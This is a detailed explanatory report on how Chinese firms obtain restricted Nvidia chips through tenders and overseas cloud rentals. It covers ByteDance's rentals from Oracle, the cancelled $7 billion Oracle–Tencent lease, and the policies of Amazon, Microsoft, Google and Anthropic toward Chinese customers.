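Other researchers have mostly found purchases rather than rentals. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), an average of about $30,000 each. C4ADS also found that buyers often hid the chips inside large orders covering many products, so searching tender titles for chip names would miss them.

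The Fujian college's tender made a purchase look larger than it was, but a tender can also misdescribe the chip. In April 2026 Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published a study of tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. Several universities, including SUSTech, had asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, a specification that only Nvidia's H200 meets, according to Live in the Future. This wording would have hidden a purchase of American chips.

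Some notices are too vague to show how many chips were bought or whether they were restricted. In June 2026 the Shandong Computing Center, a supercomputing centre on the Entity List, awarded a 148,500 yuan contract for Nvidia products. The notice gives the quantity as "one batch", according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). It lists an RTX 5090 graphics card without specifying whether this is the standard version, which needs a licence for China, or the slower one that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

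The data company WireScreen analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military tenders from 2019 to 2025 and found 540 requests for specific chip models, nearly half for A100s or A800s, according to The Wire China. The requests show demand, not deliveries, and the period includes years before the chip controls. Nvidia's spokesperson John Rizzo dismissed the quantities as tiny, saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a fair point about training the largest models, but a military unit needs far fewer chips to adapt or run an existing model.

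Some notices show why the buyer wanted computing power. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from ETO, a project of CSET, cites a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province. The unit wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, that worked with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The range's stated functions included "intelligent attack". ETO cautions that public documents give limited insight into the Chinese military's abilities in this area.

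The largest total comes from another Reuters review, which covered more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). This total is hardly comparable with the sums in the 2024 tenders, which were thousands of times smaller, because it mixes planned investments with signed contracts and finished installations, and includes buildings and power systems as well as chips. One site in Gansu province was due to receive thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not tell whether they had arrived. The projects were for data centres inside China, so they are evidence of demand for the chips, not of rentals from American providers.

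## What is known about ByteDance's rental of Nvidia chips from Oracle?

In June 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for AI work inside the United States. ByteDance is the Beijing company behind TikTok and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. Later evidence supports the report, and by 2025 ByteDance appears to have been one of Oracle's biggest AI customers. Neither ByteDance nor Oracle has disclosed a contract for the chips, and nobody has published a reliable count of them.

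### The June 2024 report

The Information's article, *China's Nvidia Loophole*, relied on two people with knowledge of the arrangement. Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips* repeated the article's report that ByteDance was training AI models on servers in the United States that contained H100s. ByteDance was dealing with Oracle directly, and Oracle needed no licence because the chips never left the country.

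This evidence for an American supplier was much stronger than what the Financial Times had in 2023, because two sources named both the customer and the provider. But the published accounts don't give the number of chips, the price or the starting date.

Nvidia told The Information that it supports "new AI data centers in the US" and did not address the claim about ByteDance, according to the trade publication DCD. Neither Oracle nor ByteDance is known to have replied. Oracle's silence is weak evidence either way, because it rarely discusses this customer. Ford (2024), in *Creators aren't the only ones to lose out from potential TikTok ban*, noted that Oracle left TikTok off its list of flagship cloud customers and had declined in 2020 to answer any questions about it.

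In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. In a regulatory filing that June, Oracle warned investors that the law could make it illegal to provide "internet hosting services to TikTok", and that its revenue and profits would suffer if it lost the business and could not quickly find another use for the capacity. The warning confirms that TikTok was an important customer, but it was about hosting and doesn't show which chips ByteDance was renting.

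### The deals that did not happen, or may not have

China Telecom, a large state-owned phone company, had sought a similar deal with other cloud providers, according to two people who took part in the talks. It is unknown whether China Telecom ever found an American supplier.

Two small American providers declined to rent H100s to ByteDance and China Telecom because it "seemed to go against the spirit" of the US restrictions. The published accounts don't name the providers or make clear which of them refused which customer. The refusals show that ByteDance had approached American companies other than Oracle. The providers may have lost little revenue by refusing, since H100s were scarce and other customers wanted them.

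The Information also reported, citing one person involved, that Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for US data centres that they would run themselves. This would have been a purchase rather than a rental, and probably lawful, because the headquarters test covers only chips sent abroad. Engadget pointed out that a rule aimed at cloud providers would not have stopped it, because no American provider would have been involved. There is no report that either company went ahead.

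### How Oracle came to host TikTok

Oracle won TikTok's business because of an earlier dispute about data. In 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations. Microsoft was the favourite to buy them until Oracle agreed to become TikTok's "trusted technology partner". The Information reported that the role could bring Oracle more than $1 billion a year, largely by taking business from Google and Amazon, which already had TikTok as a major cloud customer.

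Oracle was then a minor cloud company. It had experience with national security work, and its chairman and chief executive supported the Republicans, who were in power, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Rides Major Deals With OpenAI, Nvidia to Turn Around Cloud Business* (2025). In 2022 TikTok announced that all its American traffic would pass through Oracle's servers as part of Project Texas, TikTok's plan to keep American users' data away from ByteDance's staff in China.

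People familiar with the figures told Bloomberg that Oracle's annual revenue from TikTok quickly passed $1 billion and for a time exceeded revenue from the rest of its cloud infrastructure business. Kirk Materne, an analyst at Evercore ISI, estimated in 2024 that TikTok paid between $480 million and $800 million a year, which would have been 7% to 12% of Oracle's cloud infrastructure sales in the year to May 2024. The higher number is probably more accurate, because Bloomberg's sources had seen the figures and Materne was working from outside. Both estimates cover everything TikTok bought, including ordinary storage and web traffic, so neither can be used to work out how many chips it rented.

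Bloomberg established that the GPU rental began before the 2024 report. Oracle was running thousands of Nvidia GPUs for TikTok before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the rental may also be older than the first chip controls.

### Whose work ran on the chips?

TikTok needs GPUs for its app's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the next video by predicting what each user will watch. Engineers keep training it on new viewing records. ByteDance also develops language models and other generative AI. A team could train a recommendation model one week and a language model the next on the same group of H100s, and Oracle's bill would look the same.

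The published descriptions don't distinguish between recommendation models and language models. The Information wrote that the chips were for "AI computing", and Engadget wrote that they were for training AI models, which could include recommendation models. The GPUs that Oracle ran before ChatGPT's release were more likely used for recommendation. The H100s arrived when ByteDance was also competing to build language models, so they could have been used for either. The 2024 report therefore doesn't prove that ByteDance trained Doubao's models in the United States.

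Engadget placed Project Texas at the centre of the arrangement. TikTok spokesperson Brooke Oberwetter said that only vetted employees of its US Data Security unit (USDS) could access TikTok data on Oracle's cloud, according to Pirate Wires' *"Limited Exceptions" Clause Casts Doubt on TikTok's Project Texas*. Other ByteDance employees could not, whatever country they worked in. But TikTok's description of the project allowed exceptions for emergencies and for operations essential to running TikTok as a global service. Oracle did not respond when Pirate Wires asked whether it would object if USDS staff used these exceptions to share data with ByteDance's internal teams. Former ByteDance employees have called the project "largely cosmetic", according to Engadget, because the American staff regularly worked closely with managers in Beijing.

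These rules were about data, so even if TikTok followed them strictly, an engineer in Beijing with no access to American viewing records could still have used an H100 in Virginia to train a language model on public text. None of the reports establishes where the people using the chips were.

American cloud providers and a former Nvidia employee told The Information that it could be difficult to stop ByteDance from sending models trained in the United States to its headquarters. A trained model is a set of files, which a company can copy to China in hours or days. If the controls are meant to limit the AI systems that Chinese companies can build, keeping the chips in the United States achieves little once a company has sent the trained model to China.

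### The move to Malaysia

The most detailed public account of the relationship is *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, by Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which described ByteDance as Oracle's largest GPU customer. The analysts believed that ByteDance had "a few sizeable deals" in the United States, notably in Northern Virginia, but that most of the growth was in Southeast Asia. They thought the partnership had made Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, part of the world's second-largest AI data centre hub. These estimates draw on the firm's tracking of individual sites, and neither company has confirmed them.

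A rental in Johor can involve several companies. A developer builds the data centre and leases out space and power. Oracle leases some of the space and installs servers, which ByteDance rents. One of Oracle's main developers in the region is DayOne, called GDS International until January 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that DayOne had built close to 100 megawatts of capacity from nothing in under a year.

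ByteDance also leases space directly from DayOne. It was DayOne's largest customer by committed power, well ahead of Oracle in second place. SemiAnalysis expected DayOne to have more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) under contract within a year, with about half of it running and most of it serving these two customers.

SemiAnalysis forecast that the largest site shared by Oracle and ByteDance would reach 600 to 700 megawatts by mid-2026 and perhaps 2 gigawatts by 2028. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling, so 600 megawatts could power about 400,000 of them. This is not an estimate of how many chips ByteDance rents from Oracle, because the megawatts were a forecast and include space that ByteDance leases for itself. ByteDance could not install its own restricted chips in that space without a licence, so some of the site's power probably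 goes to ordinary servers, storage or less powerful chips.

SemiAnalysis also wrote that it was "widely believed" that most of Oracle's GPU capacity in Southeast Asia went to ByteDance. This is industry opinion, and Nvidia was becoming another large customer there. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was assembling tens of thousands of AI chips near Singapore for Nvidia's own use. ByteDance has also had other suppliers in Malaysia, such as Aolani Cloud, which planned to provide about 36,000 B200s, according to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026). A new data centre in Johor is therefore weak evidence that ByteDance is renting from Oracle unless both the servers' owner and the tenant are known.

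In early 2025, Oracle asked some suppliers to ship unfinished equipment out of the United States for assembly overseas, a person with direct knowledge told The Information. It wanted to get the equipment out before mid-May, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped new capacity in many countries.

### How much did ByteDance spend?

Around the end of 2024, The Information reported that ByteDance planned to spend as much as $7 billion in 2025 on access to Nvidia chips outside China. The money was part of an AI infrastructure budget of more than $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*. ByteDance denied the report, but it isn't clear which part it disputed.

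Tom's Hardware calculated that $7 billion would rent almost 615,000 H100s for a year at $1.30 an hour, and doubted that that many were available in the Middle East and Asia. The $1.30 rate was close to the lowest then on offer in the United States. At $4 an hour, the same money would rent about 200,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware also wrote that US rules barred ByteDance from using American cloud services. They did not, so some of the money could have gone to Oracle.

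Later evidence limits how much ByteDance could have been renting. In October 2025 The Information published figures from internal Oracle documents showing that the company made very little profit from renting out Nvidia chips. *Oracle Shares Tumble on Reported Slim AI Cloud Margins* (Sun, 2025) reports that Oracle took in about $900 million from Nvidia servers in the quarter that ended in August 2025, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia together accounted for 80% of its AI cloud business.

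If that share applies to the $900 million, the five customers paid about $720 million between them. SemiAnalysis ranked ByteDance first among Oracle's GPU customers. If that was still true, ByteDance paid at least a fifth of the $720 million, or $144 million, but less than the whole amount. Over a year at the same rate, it would have paid between $0.6 billion and $2.9 billion, well below its reported budget of $7 billion. Even Oracle's entire income from Nvidia servers, at $3.6 billion a year, was only about half of that budget. So either ByteDance spent much less than The Information reported, or at least about half of the money went to other suppliers.

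At $1.33 an hour, the lowest price that Tom's Hardware quoted, the $900 million in quarterly revenue would pay for about 300,000 H100s running throughout the quarter. That would be the total for all of Oracle's customers worldwide, and it is fewer than the 400,000 that the shared Johor site could in theory power. If SemiAnalysis was right about the site, most of it had yet to bring in revenue.

Oracle and other cloud companies had offered large discounts to win the biggest AI customers, according to Sun. Oracle's gross profit on its Nvidia servers was 14% of sales that quarter, compared with about 70% for the whole company. ByteDance may therefore have paid much less per chip-hour than Shenzhen University would have paid at AWS's list price.

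### Who is the customer after the TikTok sale?

In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing a sale, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. ByteDance signed an agreement with new investors that December, and in January 2026 TikTok announced a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. The deal valued TikTok's American business at around $14 billion, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

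Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15% of TikTok's US joint venture, according to DW. At Axios' valuation, Oracle's share was worth about $2.1 billion. ByteDance kept 19.9%, the largest single stake, but Americans hold most of the seven board seats, according to Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*.

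The sale split TikTok's American operations between the new company and businesses that ByteDance still owns outright, so Oracle may now have several customers instead of one.

| Possible customer | Owner | What it does | Does it have a Chinese parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok USDS Joint Venture | Mostly non-Chinese investors, with ByteDance at 19.9% | Protects US data, moderates content, retrains the recommendation algorithm | Probably not |
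| TikTok's other US companies | ByteDance | Run e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and connect the US app to the global one | Yes |
| The rest of ByteDance | ByteDance's shareholders | Develops AI models and runs its other products | Yes, or is itself the parent |

The joint venture took over the TikTok work that most obviously needs GPUs. It will retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud, according to Chain Store Age. If Oracle uses the same H100s for this as before, a Chinese company is probably no longer renting them. But ByteDance kept the advertising systems, which also use machine learning. Oracle has not disclosed how it divided the old contracts, or whether ByteDance kept any of the chips for its own models.

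The separation from ByteDance is also incomplete. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observed that the outcome looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years ago. The TikTok USDS Joint Venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. The joint venture announced that its safeguards would also cover other apps, including the video editor CapCut, but this does not show that it owns those apps or pays for their computers.

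Oracle is now the joint venture's cloud provider and part-owner, and helps review the source code as the venture's "Trusted Security Partner". In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle's chief executives that the company had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings on this work. His questions concerned Chinese influence over what Americans see, and included whether Oracle itself would retrain the algorithm. He did not ask what else ByteDance rents.

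### What does ByteDance still rent?

The TikTok sale did not affect ByteDance's rentals abroad. In November 2026 Oracle was still operating several data centres in Malaysia that served ByteDance, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Faces China Chip Rule At The Worst Possible Moment* (Scott, 2026). Scott also quoted the Bloomberg reporter Mackenzie Hawkins as saying that Chinese customers made up "a significant portion" of Oracle's business. There is no report that Oracle has ended its rentals to ByteDance, although it cancelled a lease to Tencent under pressure from Washington.

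Losing ByteDance would hurt Oracle more than Nvidia, at least at first. Nvidia has already been paid for the chips in Malaysia, while Oracle owns the capacity and recovers its cost through rent. But customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs in the previous quarter, and Oracle was renewing expiring rentals at 20% higher prices, so it could probably find new tenants, if not immediately.

Less is known about ByteDance's rentals inside the United States. SemiAnalysis's June 2025 mention of Northern Virginia appears to be the latest specific evidence, and it predates the TikTok sale.

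ByteDance seems to have expected to keep renting Nvidia chips. *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (Reuters, 2 December 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, partly in response to the November 2026 rule. It is unclear how much of ByteDance's remaining budget would go to Oracle, because ByteDance also rents from non-American providers. One of these is Britain's Nscale, whose data centre in Norway gave ByteDance access to more than 2,000 B200s, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

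## Why did Oracle's $7 billion chip lease to Tencent collapse?

Oracle reportedly cancelled the lease because Trump administration officials objected, although no rule yet forbade it. Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind WeChat, was going to rent about 100,000 AI chips in South-East Asia for five years. The Financial Times was the first to report the lease, on 30 September 2026, and its cancellation, on 4 November. Almost everything known about the case comes from unnamed people who spoke to that newspaper.

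### The September report

*Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tencent signed the lease earlier in 2026 and that it was the company's largest overseas lease from an American cloud provider. The chips were in several Oracle data centres in countries that the published accounts don't name. Tencent was paying about 30% of the $7 billion upfront.

The newspaper had two sources with knowledge of the deal, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story (*China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push*, 2026). Nine days later, neither company had confirmed the deal or disclosed which chips it covered, according to Patrizio's *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (2026).

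The reports describe the chips only as advanced and not available in China, which fits several models from both Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD. Many summaries assumed the chips were Nvidia's, but Patrizio pointed out that Oracle also rents out AMD's AI chips.

Tencent's plans for its new computing power are better documented. Executives said the company would use it first to train bigger versions of Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and then to run them. Tencent's cloud business might later rent some of it out. The executives were talking about new capacity in general and did not mention Oracle.

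### Had Tencent paid for anything, or used it?

Tencent had probably paid some money for the lease. InfoQuest, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the lease had affected Tencent's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026. Free cash flow, the money a company has left after its running costs and investments, was minus 13.8 billion yuan ($2.06 billion) that quarter, Tencent's first negative figure in more than a decade. Its chief financial officer attributed this to AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing.

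Thirty per cent of $7 billion is $2.1 billion, almost exactly the shortfall. The match is partly a coincidence, because free cash flow combines all of Tencent's income and spending. Tencent was also making other large advance payments, which helped push its capital spending up 176% to 53 billion yuan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). Still, the accounts show that Tencent could have paid Oracle upfront in the spring. In *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease*, Holloway (2026) judged the story unconfirmed but consistent with the numbers.

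There is no good evidence that Tencent ever used the chips. Dina described them as being in Oracle's data centres, which would mean at least some were installed. But the November accounts describe what the lease "would have" given Tencent, which suggests Tencent had received little or no capacity. Some, including Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), also call the deal "proposed", which conflicts with the earlier report that Tencent had signed. A signed contract with money already paid would be much harder to drop than a proposal, and it isn't known whether Oracle returned any money.

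### Was $1.60 an hour cheap?

The reported terms imply a price of about $1.60 per chip-hour. At 8,760 hours a year, 100,000 chips running for five years provide 4.38 billion chip-hours, and the price is $7 billion divided by that total.

Tencent's hourly cost was 43% below standard rates for an H100, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026). That implies a standard rate of about $2.80 an hour, which would have brought the lease to $12.3 billion. AWS's list price for an H100 was higher still, at $6.88 an hour in September. Tencent's price was low but not unheard of, since Northwestern Polytechnical University had paid a Chinese supplier about $1.60 an hour for newer H200s in January.

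The length of the contract could explain most of the gap. Cloud companies charge far less per hour to customers who commit for years, because they no longer risk having idle chips. In 2023 AWS's price for a three-year H100 reservation was 56% below its on-demand price. Tencent was committing to a huge number of chips for five years. Oracle had also given its biggest AI customers large discounts before.

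Older chips could also explain the low price, but the H100 was itself an older chip by 2026, having gone on sale in 2022. To rent for less than an H100, the chips would have to be weaker, such as A100s, or be in servers that had already earned back much of their cost. A100s seem unlikely because Tencent wanted to train bigger models. AMD chips are a better candidate, since they have often rented for less than comparable Nvidia ones. If the chips were B200s, the discount was much deeper than it looks. A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, so Tencent would have been paying about $0.70 per H100-equivalent hour. It isn't possible to tell how good the deal was without knowing the chip model.

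**Oracle's need for cash** is easier to document. AI spending had kept its free cash flow negative for several quarters, and its shares had fallen 29.5% in 2026 before the lease became public. It had recently arranged $20 billion of funding at interest rates of up to 8.65%, according to *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Patrizio described Tencent's upfront payment as a substantial source of funding for Oracle's data centres.

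But that payment was not worth enough to explain the discount. If Oracle would otherwise have borrowed at 8.65%, receiving 30% on the first day and the rest evenly over five years would have been worth as much to it as an evenly paid contract of about $7.5 billion, or $1.70 per chip-hour. This closes less than a tenth of the gap with the H100 rate. The cash could have been worth more if lenders were becoming unwilling to lend to Oracle at all, but its $20 billion funding round suggests that they weren't.

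The timing of the contract may have mattered more. Rental prices were climbing in the autumn, according to Downing's headline. If the lease affected Tencent's accounts in the second quarter, the companies had agreed on the price by June at the latest. Comparing that price with an October rate therefore makes the lease look cheaper than it was when they signed.

The $1.60 figure also assumes that Tencent would have had every chip from the start. Large installations usually open in stages. If the average chip had arrived a year into a fixed five-year term, Tencent would have had four years of use from it and paid $2.00 an hour.

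### The pressure on Oracle

Oracle dropped the deal after US officials raised concerns about it with the company, according to Stan's summary of the Financial Times report. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) attributes the account of these concerns to two people familiar with the plan. Reuters again could not immediately verify the story. TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) adds that Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

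The published accounts don't identify the officials or their departments, or say when they approached Oracle. They don't mention an order, a refused licence or a threatened penalty. As far as is publicly known, officials only told the company that they disliked a lawful contract. The Financial Times had reported in September that US rules allowed overseas leases of this kind.

Oracle had reasons to listen to officials who objected to the lease. BIS could attach conditions to any licence Oracle needed to ship chips abroad, and Oracle's stake in TikTok's US joint venture had depended on President Trump's delays in enforcing the sale law. The officials may also have told Oracle that new restrictions were coming. The cancellation became public before BIS published the November 2026 rule, which took effect fifteen days later. A company expecting such a rule would have little reason to start a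 five-year lease that might soon need a licence. But none of this is known to have come up in the conversations.

Cancelling may also have cost Oracle less than the $7 billion price suggests. Demand for its GPUs was strong, and Oracle would earn more if it could rent the same chips to someone else for over $1.60 an hour, provided it could manage without Tencent's upfront payment.

Oracle continued renting to ByteDance, another Chinese company, but Tencent's case differed in at least two ways that might have mattered to officials. The lease was new, so Oracle could drop it without shutting down a working service. Tencent was also on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although that listing did not forbid the rental.

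Tencent also came under pressure in China. Senior officials from Guangdong, its home province, visited the company and urged it to support Chinese chips. EconoTimes attributes this to one person and treats it as separate from the American intervention. The visit might have made Tencent less willing to fight for the lease, but the officials are not reported to have asked Tencent to withdraw, and it was Oracle that cancelled.

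### A bad week for offshore chips

The cancellation came while Washington was paying unusual attention to Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. On 29 October the New York Times reported that a suspected Chinese intelligence operation had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang then acknowledged a close personal relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips since June 2024.

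On 3 November, the day before the news about Oracle, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their capacity. It is unclear whether Oracle was one of those partners. Such a limit alone would not have ruled out the Tencent lease, but it could have mattered in South-East Asia, where ByteDance was widely thought to use most of Oracle's GPUs.

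Senators demanded on 11 November that the administration preserve its records on Nvidia's chip exports, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They noted that the Justice Department was reportedly investigating Megaspeed for diverting chips to China, and complained that officials had known of concerns about the company but had not moved to block chips from reaching it. Their complaint was about physical smuggling, which was much less of a risk with Oracle's lease because Oracle would have kept the servers. The timing makes it plausible that the Megaspeed scandal made officials stricter about any large Chinese deal in the region, but they may have approached Oracle before the scandal broke.

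### Was the objection reasonable?

Neither Oracle nor Tencent appears to have defended the lease publicly, and no official appears to have explained the objection to it. The arguments come from commentators and from the older debate about cloud access.

Patrizio argued against the deal, saying that export controls on shipments become less effective when a customer can rent the same computing power in another country. The size of this lease strengthens that argument, because Tencent would have had 100,000 chips for five years, most of a chip's useful life. If Tencent had rented spare capacity to its own cloud customers, Oracle might not have known who the final users were.

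The case for the deal is that it was legal, would have brought an American company $7 billion, nearly a third of it immediately, and would have left the chips under that company's control. The cancellation supports the argument about control, because Oracle could withdraw the chips after hearing from officials, which it could not have done if Tencent had owned them.

But as Tan noted about cutting off cloud access, Washington can carry out such a threat only once. A Chinese company that has lost one American lease will be slower to depend on another. The Guangdong officials already wanted Tencent to buy Chinese chips, and the cancellation gave them a good argument for doing so.

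### What Tencent lost

On an earnings call on 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that advanced computing power had become scarcer overseas, whether rented or built. He said this would affect training and might delay the release of Tencent's next generation of models, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Lau did not name Oracle. The call took place two weeks after the cancellation and a day before the new rule took effect, so he could have been referring to either or both.

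Lau was less worried about running finished models, which he thought Chinese chips could fully support. He expected all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips eventually.

Tencent was still spending heavily on computing in the third quarter. Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing, according to 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*. The prepayments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, or nearly $13 billion, about six times the upfront share of the Oracle lease. Tencent did not disclose how much of this went to suppliers abroad. The quarter ended five weeks before the cancellation became public, so any refund from Oracle would appear in later accounts. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts that prepayments would decline and might reverse in some quarters, but he did not connect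 this with Oracle.

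## What have Amazon, Microsoft and Google said and done about Chinese customers?

Unlike Oracle, none of the three companies is known to have cancelled a rental to a Chinese customer under pressure. Amazon told reporters that it obeys the law, and it withdrew some of its Chinese-language advertising. Microsoft has said little in public but has built a large business selling OpenAI's models to Chinese companies. The main evidence that Microsoft and Google rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies is a 2024 news report, and published accounts of that report name no customers.

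### Amazon's words and its advertising

When Reuters asked about the Chinese tenders in 2024, an AWS spokesperson said the company "complies with all applicable U.S. laws, including trade laws", inside and outside China. This was probably true but not very informative, because US law then allowed almost any rental of chips located outside China. In the published reply, AWS didn't say whether it rented restricted chips to Chinese customers in general, and gave a specific answer only about the vocational college in Fujian.

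Amazon was looking for Chinese business. Two former executives told Reuters that it had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients, both in China and overseas, according to VOA. In May 2024 Chu Ruisong, the president of AWS Greater China, promoted Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to finished AI models, at an AI conference in Shanghai. Chu said Bedrock's models included Anthropic's Claude 3. AWS's Chinese-language posts also advertised "world-class AI models" and named a Chinese games company, Source Technology, as a client using Claude.

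After Reuters contacted Amazon, the company added a note to dozens of these posts explaining that some services were not available in its China regions. It deleted several others, including the one about Source Technology, without giving a reason.

The added note was about where AWS ran its services, but Anthropic's ban depended on where the customer was. A developer in Shanghai could read that the Beijing region did not offer Claude and open an overseas account instead. The state-backed chip-design centre in the Reuters tenders had bought an overseas AWS account to use Claude.

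Reuters wrote that Amazon had offered Chinese organisations advanced chips as well as models, but the advertisements it described were all for models. The advertisements show that AWS wanted Chinese AI customers, but not how many of those customers rented H100s.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

In 2024 Anthropic's ban on using Claude in China depended only on location, and it also applied to Bedrock customers. Anthropic said a Chinese company's subsidiary could use Claude if the subsidiary was in a supported region outside China. For example, a Shenzhen games company could use Claude at its Singapore subsidiary but not at its head office. Chinese companies with overseas offices could therefore buy the service legitimately, so Chu's speech was not necessarily an invitation to break Anthropic's terms.

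Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended that allowance in September 2025. The new terms ban any company whose ownership subjects it to control from a country where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the company operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country. The Singapore subsidiary would lose access, and so would any company it owned. A joint venture with a small Chinese stake, such as TikTok's US venture (19.9% owned by ByteDance), would pass the 50% test, but Anthropic could still exclude it if it decided that the Chinese shareholder had control.

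Anthropic's first reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even against their managers' wishes. Its second was that Chinese companies could use Claude to improve their own models, partly through distillation (training one model on another's answers). The second reason is about business as well as security, because the improved models would compete with Anthropic's.

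Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which also called the rule the first of its kind that a major American AI company had announced. The ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

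Anthropic's rule resembles BIS's headquarters test for chip exports because both treat a subsidiary according to its parent company rather than its own address. But Anthropic's rule covers only Anthropic's services. After September 2025, the games company's Singapore subsidiary could no longer use Claude, but it could still lawfully rent H100s from AWS and train its own model. AWS is not known to have adopted an ownership rule for its chips.

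### The 2024 report on Microsoft and Google

The Information reported in 2024 that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure were offering to rent Nvidia's AI chips in data centres outside China to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups. According to The Express Tribune, The Information's sources on Microsoft were an employee who knew about the services and a person directly involved in the sales. They said the chips included A100s and H100s.

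The evidence on Google is thinner. One person said Google let customers in China use servers outside the mainland, and that Google was confident this complied with US export controls. Google has no cloud region in mainland China, so customers there must use servers elsewhere. The summaries don't specify which Nvidia chips Google was offering. Neither Microsoft nor Google's parent, Alphabet, immediately replied to Reuters.

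The published accounts don't name a customer or data centre for either company, or give a price or number of chips. Someone who handled the sales was involved, which suggests that Microsoft had at least some Chinese customers for these servers, but they could have been renting a few chips or thousands.

The location of the data centres is also uncertain. According to heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft*, they were mainly in the United States, but the opening of the original article placed them only "outside China". Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries, because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. That preference would help explain why there is so little evidence of Chinese companies renting chips in the United States, apart from ByteDance's deal with Oracle.

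The Information also described a sector of smaller companies, a few American and many European or Asian, that rented Nvidia servers to Chinese customers. A customer that Microsoft or Google turned away could have rented from one of these companies instead.

### Microsoft's bigger business is in models

Later reports on Microsoft include customers' names and the sums involved, but they mostly concern finished AI models. In 2024, Reuters said Microsoft did not answer its questions about the two tenders that mentioned Azure, one from the carmaker Changan and one from Sichuan University. The university's order was probably worth no more than $1,200.

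ByteDance was on track to pay Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for AI and cloud services, Ford and Hawkins reported in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (Bloomberg, June 2026). People familiar with the business said ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and mainly used OpenAI's models. Tencent, the payments company Ant Group and the delivery company Meituan were also large buyers.

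Microsoft sets its own policy on who may buy OpenAI's models, but its agreements with OpenAI keep the models out of data centres in China for fear of theft. Chinese customers instead use the models over the internet from data centres in places such as Singapore. Microsoft's chips abroad therefore run the models for Chinese companies, but those companies are buying access to the models rather than renting the chips.

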